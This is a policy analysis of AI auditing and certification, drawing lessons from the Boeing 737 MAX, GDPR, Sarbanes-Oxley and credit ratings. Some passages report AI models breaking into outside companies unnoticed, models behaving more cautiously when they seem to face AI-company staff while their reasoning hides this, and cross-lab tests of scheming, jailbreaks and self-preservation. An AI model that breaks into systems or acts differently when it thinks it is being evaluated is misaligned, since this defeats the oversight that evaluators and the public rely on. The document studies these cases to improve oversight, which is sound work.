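The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers do much of the work of certifying their own aircraft. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and led to several investigations of this arrangement. The most detailed account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

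The FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers because it has limited staff and the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft better. For the 737 MAX, selected Boeing employees, still paid by Boeing, checked on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design met the rules. Regulators in other countries have similar arrangements, and the FAA has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex.

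The programme was meant to let Boeing handle familiar, low-risk work while the FAA kept the new and safety-critical parts. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

One of the new parts was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on readings from only one of two sensors, and in both crashes a faulty reading set it off repeatedly. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Without that understanding, a regulator cannot tell which tasks are too important to delegate.

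Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 a Boeing representative raised concerns within the company, including about repeated activation of MCAS, but did not pass them on to the FAA. The House committee found several cases in which representatives kept important safety information from the FAA because no rule required them to share it. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".

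Senior FAA managers also sometimes overruled safety recommendations from the agency's own experts in ways that favoured Boeing, including one about the MAX's rudder cables. After the crashes, while the FAA was retesting the MAX, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

American airlines had an excellent safety record while checks were delegated, with one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The House committee also examined only Boeing's programme. The case is therefore strong evidence against letting people who answer to the manufacturer check new technology, but only weak evidence against delegating routine checks.

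Most of a frontier model is new technology, and no American regulator has the expertise in AI that the FAA once had in aircraft. Governments never certified AI models themselves, so they have not delegated that work. But the White House accord and the Illinois law both start from controls or plans that the developer writes. Freedman and Hadfield cite Boeing as an example of good oversight because the company would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural fault could fly. With MCAS, though, the FAA had the final say but lacked the information it needed to decide.

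An AI regulator could avoid two of these failures with fairly few resources by requiring a developer's safety staff to report serious concerns to it directly and by keeping a list of tasks that the developer may not take over. It would still need enough experts of its own to understand the reports and update the list.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each turned off some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini.

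| What OpenAI tested | What it found | What complicates the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores | The test was too easy to separate them |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini | In one scenario, Claude was level with o3 after allowing for grading errors |
| Answering factual questions | Claude refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers | The models could not search the web |
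| Scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall | Each model did unusually well or badly on particular parts of the test |

One of OpenAI's tests probably overstated how well Claude follows instructions. OpenAI's testers had written a series of conversations to make the company's own models disobey their instructions, then replayed them to Claude. Claude did slightly better than o3, but it may have had other weaknesses that these conversations were not designed to find. A developer that reuses its existing tests on a rival's model can therefore overrate that model, even if the developer would like to find faults.

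Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for excessive flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI said these results broadly matched its existing research priorities. It also valued Anthropic's tests of situations it had not concentrated on, such as whistleblowing.

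The results came too late to help most buyers, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5 and, according to SQ Magazine, the tests also preceded Claude Opus 4.1. The magazine adds that Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. A developer needs its rival's permission to evaluate a closed model, just as any other outsider does.

Developers that test each other's models have staff and computing power that most independent evaluators lack. But a company has a reason to make a rival look bad, and a reason to be lenient if that rival is also testing its models. Unreleased models are harder to include because a tester could learn commercial secrets from them. A start-up without a large testing team has little to offer in such an exchange, so it could be left out or have its models judged by much larger competitors.

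The 2025 exchange was voluntary, and neither company could block the other's releases, so it provides little evidence that large developers already have authority to judge their rivals. The danger would be greater if an industry body with power over releases borrowed its testers from its biggest members. Such a body could let competitors suggest tests but have independent staff choose and grade them. It could also publish the tested company's reply with the results.

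### What in-house teams and outsiders find

One argument for in-house testing is that a developer's staff know the product. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's team for attacking its own AI systems, said that understanding a product well helps in understanding the harm it could do. A developer's staff can also test a model during training, when faults may be easier to fix and have not yet reached customers.

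In-house teams also share some of their methods. Microsoft released PyRIT, its software for finding risks in generative AI, for anyone to use. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to build test situations for other models. A small developer or a university can use such tools without paying to develop them, which reduces the large developers' advantage.

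But being inside the company doesn't guarantee that a team finds problems first. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. According to Freedman and Hadfield, it found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier and that nobody had noticed at the time. The public learned of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them.

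In-house testers may see better behaviour than customers do. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, which gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason longer and more critically, when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the person. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices may have the same problem if the model takes them for staff.

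Commercial pressure can also limit what a team tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may press its safety staff to narrow a test or approve a model early to meet a release date, and that close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct comparison of what developers and outsiders cover, though it is limited to social impacts such as bias and environmental harm. It draws on 186 release reports from developers, 183 later evaluations and interviews with developers. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined in some areas, including bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers could say authoritatively where the training data came from or how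 much training cost.

This comparison covers only what developers publish. They may test more than that, so some of the gap could come from secrecy rather than neglect. The effect on the hospital is much the same, because it cannot use test results it never sees.

Outsiders also need a way to get the flaws they find fixed. At the Stanford workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said he reports AI flaws by doing little more than writing a paper and posting it online. He added that a flaw in a model may affect every company that builds on that model, so it is unclear whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a central system to send each report to all the developers it may concern. The paper does not measure how many flaws in-house teams and outsiders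 each find.

Brundage and colleagues write that UK AISI and its American counterpart found safety issues in tests before release, and that developers addressed them before the models went on sale. In September 2025 OpenAI described another case, in which the American institute examined the released version of ChatGPT Agent. The institute found two flaws that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's own team had evidently missed the combination, but only that team could fix the flaws, which it did within one business day.

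Some reviews now combine insiders' and outsiders' knowledge. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its wishes as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with reviews by other employees and by METR. Its staff could draw on what they knew about the models, while METR could challenge the method and the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits to reach AAL-1, the lowest level on their assurance scale. But the company still wrote the first draft, so the reviewers could easily have missed a danger that its staff had not thought of.

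### People, shares and computing power

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of experts. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction, so that nobody audits recent colleagues or a company they hope to join. A long period could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. As a compromise, someone who has recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, under a lead auditor with no such tie.

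The lead auditor could then become a figurehead for the subcontractor who does the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A narrower rule might bar people only from auditing their former employer. That would keep more experts available, but a former OpenAI employee who audits Anthropic may still own OpenAI shares and could gain from a harsh report.

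Rules on shareholdings should therefore cover competitors too. If an evaluator owns $2 million of shares in a developer, a report that lowers the share price by 1% costs the evaluator $20,000. Selling the shares first would remove the conflict, but former employees often cannot sell shares in private companies at short notice. If a company is publicly traded, an evaluator may own its shares indirectly through an index fund. Brundage and colleagues propose banning lead auditors from holding shares directly, which is a sensible start but does not address the conflict of an evaluator who hopes to work for the company next year.

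Secondments, in which one organisation lends staff to another, can spread knowledge faster than hiring. Evaluators who spend time inside a developer learn how its systems work and whom to ask, but they may come to see the developer's staff as colleagues. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, called Anthropic's plan to seat evaluators among its employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators among developers would reduce that risk.

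Lending a developer's engineers to a regulator carries the risk seen at Boeing, because the engineers expect to return to their employer. A regulator could use them to train its staff or explain a technique, but should keep them away from decisions about their own company and its rivals. Having the regulator pay their salaries during the loan would also be safer.

Public computing power would help outsiders most with downloadable models, which they can run on any suitable machine. A university could then make the 100,000 attempts needed to find a rare fault without asking the developer for credits. Testing closed models would still depend on the developer's cooperation. A law could require each developer to supply a set amount of computing power for every audit and let the auditor decide how to use it.

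## What audits cost and how they change competition between developers

Auditing a small developer costs nearly as much as auditing a large one, because auditors run much the same tests however many customers the model has. This favours large developers, but a certificate that buyers trust helps unknown ones. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the fee and on how accurate the audit is.

### A fee of 1 million

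In the market described earlier, half the AI models are good, a good one costs 70 to supply, and buyers pay about 87 for a model that passed the audit. A good model passes 90% of the time, so its seller expects to earn about 15.5 a unit before paying the auditor.

Now suppose the audit costs 1 million, whatever the result. A seller of 100,000 units pays 10 a unit for the audit, still earns 5.5 a unit after paying for it, and so applies. An equally good seller of 20,000 units would pay 50 a unit, more than three times what it could earn, so it leaves. A seller of this quality has to sell about 64,000 units to break even.

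In this example the small seller loses nothing, because without an audit buyers paid too little to keep any good model on sale. An audit can do more harm in a market where good models already sell. Suppose 80% of models are good. Without an audit, buyers pay 86, and every seller of a good model earns 16 a unit. Once the audit exists, large sellers apply and small ones can't afford to. If small sellers supply a tenth of the market, and buyers can't tell a model that failed from one that nobody audited, only 48% of the models without a pass are good. Buyers offer 64 for them, so the small sellers withdraw good models that they sold at a profit before the audit.

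A high fee has the advantage of discouraging sellers of poor models from applying. A seller of 50,000 units pays 20 a unit. Among sellers of that size, if only those with good models apply, a pass is worth the full 100, and a seller with a good model expects to earn 27 before the fee. A seller with a poor model would expect only 14, which is less than the fee, so it stays away. But buyers would have to know how large the fee was relative to the seller's sales, and a seller of 20,000 units still couldn't afford it.

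### What an unknown developer gains

The table compares two developers with equally good models. Buyers think there is an 80% chance that the famous developer's model is good, but only a 30% chance that the unknown developer's is.

| Developer | Price without an audit | Price after passing an audit that 20% of poor models pass | Price after passing an audit that 5% of poor models pass |
|---|---|---|---|
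| Famous | 86 | 96 | 99 |
| Unknown | 51 | 76 | 92 |

The more lenient audit cuts the price difference between the two developers from 35 to 20, and the stricter one cuts it to 7. With either audit, the unknown developer can charge more than its cost of 70 per unit. To recover a fee of 1 million, it would have to sell about 182,000 units with the more lenient audit but only about 51,000 with the stricter one, because it earns more on each unit.

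A lenient audit protects famous developers because buyers keep relying on names they know. Making audits easier to pass could therefore hurt the small developers it was meant to help. Small developers would benefit more from audits that were cheaper but just as accurate.

### Who shares the bill

The next table again uses the market where half the models are good. A seller of a good model applies if the fee is below about 15.5 a unit.

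| Arrangement | Large seller pays per unit | Small seller pays per unit | Does the small seller apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fee for everyone | 10 | 50 | No |
| Fee in proportion to sales, with one large seller for each small one | 16.7 | 16.7 | No, and the large seller leaves too |
| Fee in proportion to sales, with two large sellers for each small one | 13.6 | 13.6 | Yes |
| Subsidy of 700,000 for the small seller | 10 | 15 | Yes |
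| Other firms sell 80,000 units built on the small seller's model and share its fee | 10 | 10 | Yes |

Scaling the fee to sales works only if there are enough large sellers to help pay for the small ones' audits, and it doesn't reduce the total cost. The small seller's audit costs 1 million, but the trade it makes possible is worth only about 540,000. A subsidy is worthwhile only if there are other benefits, for example if the small seller grows, forces its rivals to cut their prices, or sells a model whose faults could hurt people who never bought it.

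Reusing an audit saves money. The small seller's audit cost stays at 50 a unit if five hospital groups accept one report, but rises to 250 if each group insists on doing its own audit. Desai warns that an assessment process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market.

### Estimates and the people who made them

Few published prices exist for AI audits. Brundage and colleagues give a range of a few hundred thousand to several million dollars a year. That range comes partly from would-be auditors, who know the work but have an interest in making it look affordable.

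Cost estimates can vary widely even for a duty much lighter than an audit. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a Biden-era proposal that companies with advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At $100 an hour, that is about $33,000 per company. Industry groups called the estimate far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company.

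Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, and thinks officials underestimate such costs. As a check, Rinehart asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and they estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. This is weak evidence because the chatbots may only be repeating complaints from the internet.

According to the article, a privacy risk assessment can cost more if a company has to hire someone to do it. California's economists assumed that an assessment would take a company's own staff 120 hours and cost $6,768. A small business without such staff might hire a consultant at $148 an hour and pay $17,760 for the same 120 hours.

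Two widely repeated estimates say that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites both. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the €400,000 to a 2024 article by Koh and colleagues and the 17% to a 2021 paper by Laurer and colleagues, who had worked on cost estimates for the European Commission. The Commission was proposing the law, so it had no reason to want a high figure. High costs do, however, support the argument in *Computational Compliance* that companies will have to automate compliance.

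The two figures have different consequences for competition. A cost of 17% is the same proportional burden for every developer, while a cost of €400,000 adds 40% to a project with a budget of €1 million and 0.04% to one with a budget of €1 billion. Both figures are upper limits for whole compliance programmes, not prices for an independent audit, and the 17% predates the Act's final text by three years. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) adds that small firms and individual developers often lack the expertise to work out what the law requires of them, a problem they face before any audit begins.

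### After Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, made websites more careful about sharing visitors' data with the companies that supply their advertising, visitor statistics and other services. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) records which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used. The researchers' software opened each homepage as if from France, just before the GDPR took effect and then repeatedly until December.

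Within a week, the average website's number of suppliers fell about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, equivalent to going from ten equal-sized suppliers to between eight and nine. Google's and Facebook's services drove the increase in concentration.

By the end of the year, the overall effect had disappeared, but the market for advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The long-run figures are less reliable than the first week's because the study had no comparable group of websites unaffected by the law, and the use of suppliers was already growing. The study measured how many sites used each supplier, not what suppliers charged.

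The websites in the study chose larger suppliers, and the study does not show that small ones left because they couldn't afford to comply. The websites may have seen a large supplier as a smaller legal risk. A hospital worried about being sued over a wrong dose might choose a famous AI developer for the same reason. This part of the evidence applies well to AI, and it suggests that certificates could help by reassuring the hospital about a developer it doesn't know. The shift would probably be slower in AI, because a website can remove a supplier in an afternoon, while a hospital may need months to replace a model connected to its records.

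The GDPR also created business for people who help others comply. Use of privacy-related suppliers more than doubled in seven months.

### Small companies and Sarbanes–Oxley

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the American law passed after the Enron scandal, is a closer comparison because it requires an audit. Under section 404, managers must assess the internal controls that keep the company's accounts accurate, and an outside auditor must report on that assessment.

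Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million could delay complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this cut-off as a natural experiment, since companies just above and just below it should otherwise be similar. Section 404 made companies report their earnings more conservatively, as Congress intended. It also imposed costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small firms.

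Audit fees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took a much larger share of revenue at small companies than at large ones. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives median audit fees for 2004, the year the internal-control reports began. Among companies with a market value of up to $75 million, the fee was 1.14% of revenue for those that filed the new report and 0.79% for those that didn't. Among companies worth more than $1 billion, it was 0.13% and 0.07%. The gap between filers and non-filers was therefore about six times as large for the smallest companies, although filers may have differed from non-filers in other ways.

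Congress later made the exemption from the auditor's report permanent for the smallest companies. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), by the US government's audit office (GAO), studied companies that outgrew the exemption. In its sample, the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the first year and then mostly levelled off.

Exemptions may have drawbacks too. GAO examined 100 cases in which companies had to correct published accounts. Of the exempt companies, 73% admitted both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. The sample is small enough that this gap could be due to chance. It also includes only companies that had made errors, so it can't show whether exempt companies make more of them.

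The evidence from Section 404 illustrates the fixed-cost problem well but is a poor guide to its size in AI. An extra $219,000 matters to a company worth $75 million, but it would barely affect a developer that spends $1 billion on its models. The evidence therefore applies better to small sellers of medical or hiring software than to the companies that current American audit rules cover.

### When the queue costs more than the fee

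The EU's medical device rules show another way certification can hurt small firms. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from a "notified body", an inspection organisation that a national authority has approved. Stricter rules took effect in May 2021, and manufacturers had to replace their old certificates by May 2024. The notified bodies couldn't process the applications in time. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, partly to prevent shortages in hospitals.

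A manufacturer with hundreds of approved products can keep selling them while a new one awaits approval, but a start-up with one product has nothing else to sell. If the start-up spends €300,000 a month, a year's delay costs it €3.6 million, which could easily exceed the fee.

If regulators or large buyers required a certificate first, a shortage of auditors could keep a developer from releasing or selling its model. Most AI audit rules don't yet create this danger, because they let a developer release its model before the audit is complete. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that would license outside assessors, sensibly delays its strictest assessment duty until a year after the government first licenses an assessor with room for a client. The bill sets no such condition for its ordinary annual audit.

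### Who is big enough to need an audit

American rules use size thresholds to try to spare small developers. The Illinois audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins. DLA Piper (2026) sees the Illinois, California and New York laws together as an emerging national standard for transparency. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the tiers in the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

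| Rule | Size test | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A model above a set amount of training computation, and more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Annual audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Annual audit |
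| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | The same, but with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation that reports at least every six months |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue test | The developer must evaluate the model but may do so itself |

These thresholds cover very few companies. *Illinois SB 315 is a governance framework*, by the AI management software vendor Airia, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as the kind of company the Illinois law covers. A $5 million audit would cost a developer just above $500 million in revenue about 1% of that revenue. A company that barely qualifies as "large" under the FRONTIER Act spends about $333 million a year on AI, and the same audit would add 1.5% to that spending. For a company that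 barely qualifies as "very large", it would add 0.15%. The burden is proportionally heavier for smaller developers, but fees of this size are unlikely to decide who can compete at the frontier.

Which developers must be audited depends on whether a bill measures revenue, spending or both. A June draft in the House of Representatives looked only at revenue and left out every developer with $50 million or less. The July bill adds spending, and it gives even a developer with no revenue some duties if it trains a frontier model. But the audit applies only to "large" developers, which must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A start-up that has raised billions and sells nothing would not be audited, even though it could build a dangerous model before it has any customers.

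The state and federal thresholds also cover different companies. Suppose a frontier developer earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years. Illinois would require an audit, but the FRONTIER Act would not. Because the Act would also stop states from imposing this kind of audit requirement on developers, the company would apparently not have to undergo any outside audit.

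Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. This incentive looks weak at the revenue thresholds, because a developer near $500 million that grows by 10% gains $50 million, far more than an audit costs. Staying below the computing threshold is more tempting, since a developer can stop training slightly early or split the work. *Red Teaming AI Policy* uses the word "avoision" for conduct in the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It argues that high compliance costs and heavy EU fines make it attractive to satisfy the law's wording while escaping its purpose.

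The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) blocks the simplest ways to stay under its thresholds. It adds up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, and it counts computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training. But it leaves a gap because officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability, a model that once took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations will take 0.75 × 10²⁶, and its developer will fall outside the rules even though the model is just as dangerous.

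The EU relies less on exempting small firms and more on helping them. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists support for small firms under the AI Act, including training, advice and priority access to "sandboxes", where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. The Act also requires lower assessment fees for small firms, in proportion to their size. Many developers of high-risk systems need no outside assessor. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes that the Act lets certain classes of them check their own compliance, a procedure called internal control.

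Exempting a small developer from an audit saves it the fee but leaves it without a certificate. If a hospital buys only audited models, the exempt developer must pay for an audit anyway or lose the sale. Small developers would benefit more from a right to opt in to the same audit as large developers and pay a reduced fee.

### Free models and borrowed ones

A developer that gives its model away can't add the audit fee to the price. Suppose a small developer releases a model that companies download and run for a million users, while only 20,000 people pay to use the developer's own service. The developer would have to recover 50 times as much from each paying customer as it would if the million users shared the fee. The companies that host the model would benefit from the certificate without paying for it. They could share the cost, but each would prefer to wait for the others to pay.

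Downloadable models also have an advantage, because the file stays the same unless someone modifies it. A hospital can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one in the audit report to confirm it has the tested version. But the fingerprint covers only the weights, not the instructions or filters that a hosting company adds. Anyone can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act has no general exemption for open-weight models. Releasing a model's weights is one of the changes that can require a new risk assessment, with a public report. The Act would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no American business, and that developer's model would stay online while American competitors paid for audits.

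Firms that build on someone else's model are mostly outside the American audit rules. A start-up that sells a tool for writing discharge letters could rely on the audit of the underlying model and pay only for tests of its own additions, such as the connection to patients' records. This is one of the best ways to reduce costs for small firms, but it also makes them more dependent on developers with audited models, which will tend to be the largest. If the start-up switches to another model, it may have to repeat its tests. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* suggests that portability rules can make switching cheaper, but warns that they can also increase the cost of monitoring.

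It is unclear when building on a model counts as developing one. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with whatever a later developer adds. Under a literal reading, a ten-person company that lightly retrains a huge downloadable model might count as a frontier developer. It would not need an audit, but it would have to publish reports on its model and disclose serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. European Commission guidelines from 2025 are clearer. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

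### Why large developers ask for audits

In September 2026 OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had told one of the sponsors that the company could support the bill's system of independent verification organisations.

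Critics of such announcements suspect that a company wants rules its rivals will struggle to meet. In the fixed-fee example, the seller of 100,000 units might gladly pay 10 a unit if that removed its smaller competitors. A company that already works with outside assessors would also have less to change to comply than one that doesn't.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't fit this suspicion well. Its verification system applies only to "very large" developers, a group that includes no start-ups. Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill covers "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) also asked Congress to exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier, and to avoid "entrenching incumbents".

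Critics have a better argument about California's SB 1119, which OpenAI endorsed in the same article. The bill would require independent audits of companion chatbots used by children. Small companies also make companion chatbots, and the cost of an audit could matter much more to them than to frontier developers. The bill may still be worth that cost if it protects children.

A careful developer can also want compulsory audits because they stop rivals from winning business by skipping tests, whether or not they burden small developers. Suppose careful testing costs each of two developers 50, and a careless developer takes 150 of business from a careful one. Each careless developer also adds 50 to what both expect to lose from a public disaster. Each then loses 100 if both are careless, but only 50 if both are careful. Yet each does better by being careless, whatever the other does. If the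 other is careful, it gains 100 instead of losing 50, and if the other is careless, it loses 100 instead of 250. Both would be better off under a law that made them test, so each has a selfish reason to support such a law even if no one leaves the market.

OpenAI's record on regulation has more than one possible explanation. *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (Axios, March 2025) described leading AI companies as having moved from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow. That August, OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. OpenAI later changed its position on some state bills, which Lehane attributes to a recent jump in what AI can do. The change also came two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, when some kind of regulation had become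 more likely.

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws such as the one in Illinois, giving OpenAI the single national standard it wanted in 2025. For a company that sells in every state, that could be worth much more than the price of an audit, and it is probably a stronger commercial motive than hurting start-ups. But OpenAI has also supported state laws, including the Illinois audit requirement, which it could have opposed while waiting for Congress.

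Much of the industry opposed that requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a fierce lobbying campaign against the Illinois law, in which Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part. New York had earlier dropped an audit requirement from its own law after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. If compulsory audits mainly benefited the largest developers, more of those developers would presumably have asked for them.

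A developer's position on audit rules that would disadvantage it is better evidence of its motives than its support for audits in general. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would still choose which licensed organisation assesses them. OpenAI could show that it wants strict audits by asking Congress to let the government assign the assessor and to keep fees affordable for small developers that opt in.

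## Competition and concentration among the evaluators

If a single organisation tested every AI model, developers could not look for a more lenient evaluator, but they would have to pay whatever the organisation charged, and buyers would see only the results it chose to publish. Economic theory suggests that competition between evaluators would help with both problems, but the history of credit ratings suggests that it can also make evaluations less accurate.

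### How little a monopoly certifier might reveal

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, asked what a profit-maximizing certifier would publish if it could discover the quality of sellers' products. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether a product meets a minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

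Suppose one AI model in five is dangerous and would cost its buyer 100. The rest are useful, with values spread evenly between 0 and 100. Developers know what their models are worth but buyers don't, and supplying a model costs nothing. A certifier fails the dangerous models and passes the rest without scoring them. Buyers will pay 50 for a model with a pass, which is the average value of a useful one. They assume that a model without a pass is dangerous and won't buy it at any price. So even the developer of a model worth 2 will pay the certifier a fee of 49 to be able to charge 50.

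If the certifier published each model's exact value instead, no developer would pay a fee higher than its own model's value. The most profitable fee would be 50, which only half the developers of useful models would pay, so the certifier's income would fall from 49 to 25 per useful model. The certifier earns more by publishing only a pass because a pass makes weak models look average, and their developers will pay for that.

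This certificate keeps dangerous models off the market, but the certifier collects nearly all of the benefit. The developer of a useful model keeps only 1, compared with the 20 that buyers would pay for any model if there were no certifier (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100). Developers of useful models would all be better off if the certificate didn't exist, but while it does, none of them can sell without it.

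Now a second certifier offers to publish exact values for a fee of 5. The developer of a model worth 90 would keep 85 instead of 1, so it switches. As the best models leave, the average value of the models with only a pass drops, and the developers of the next-best models switch too. Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure in this way.

Many real certificates show only that a product passed. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, typically keep the exact results confidential. This doesn't prove that they are exploiting a monopoly, because the US Department of Energy's voluntary Energy Star label is also a simple pass, and the department has no fee income to maximise. Shoppers may just find a pass easier to use.

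A bare pass also gives developers less reason to improve their models. In the example, raising a model's value from 60 to 90 would earn its developer nothing. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let the seller choose quality and found that a certifier raises it, but not to the level it would reach if buyers had full information. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out one advantage of vagueness, which is that when every seller gets the same certificate, nobody has a reason to bribe the certifier for a better one.

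### The third rating agency

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit ratings for decades. Their smaller rival Fitch grew quickly from the late 1990s, partly by merging with other agencies. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used Fitch's growth to study what happens when a market gains a third large evaluator.

Becker and Milbourn measured Fitch's share of ratings in each industry from 1995 to 2006, using about 1.1 million bond ratings. Fitch's average share in real estate rose from 17% in the first half of the period to 42% in the second. In air, water and road transport, it rose only from 12% to 15%. They could therefore compare how the two older agencies' ratings changed in industries where Fitch's share grew quickly and in those where it grew slowly.

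| Measure of quality | What happened to the older agencies' ratings where Fitch's share was higher |
|---|---|
| Level | They were more generous. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five |
| Agreement with the market | They explained less of the difference in the interest rates that investors demanded |
| Prediction of default | They separated safe companies from risky ones less well |

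Standard & Poor's ratings predicted default much less well where Fitch's share was high. Companies that Standard & Poor's considered speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. These figures come from one version of the analysis. The effect on rating levels was also smaller, about one company in nine, when Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and accounted for their finances.

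Becker and Milbourn think the most likely cause of this is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. A default may come ten years after the rating, so an agency profits from accuracy only through future business, and Fitch was taking some of that business. Companies shopping around for a good rating cannot easily explain it, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly all publicly issued corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer paid. A company could add a Fitch rating but could not remove a bad one from the others.

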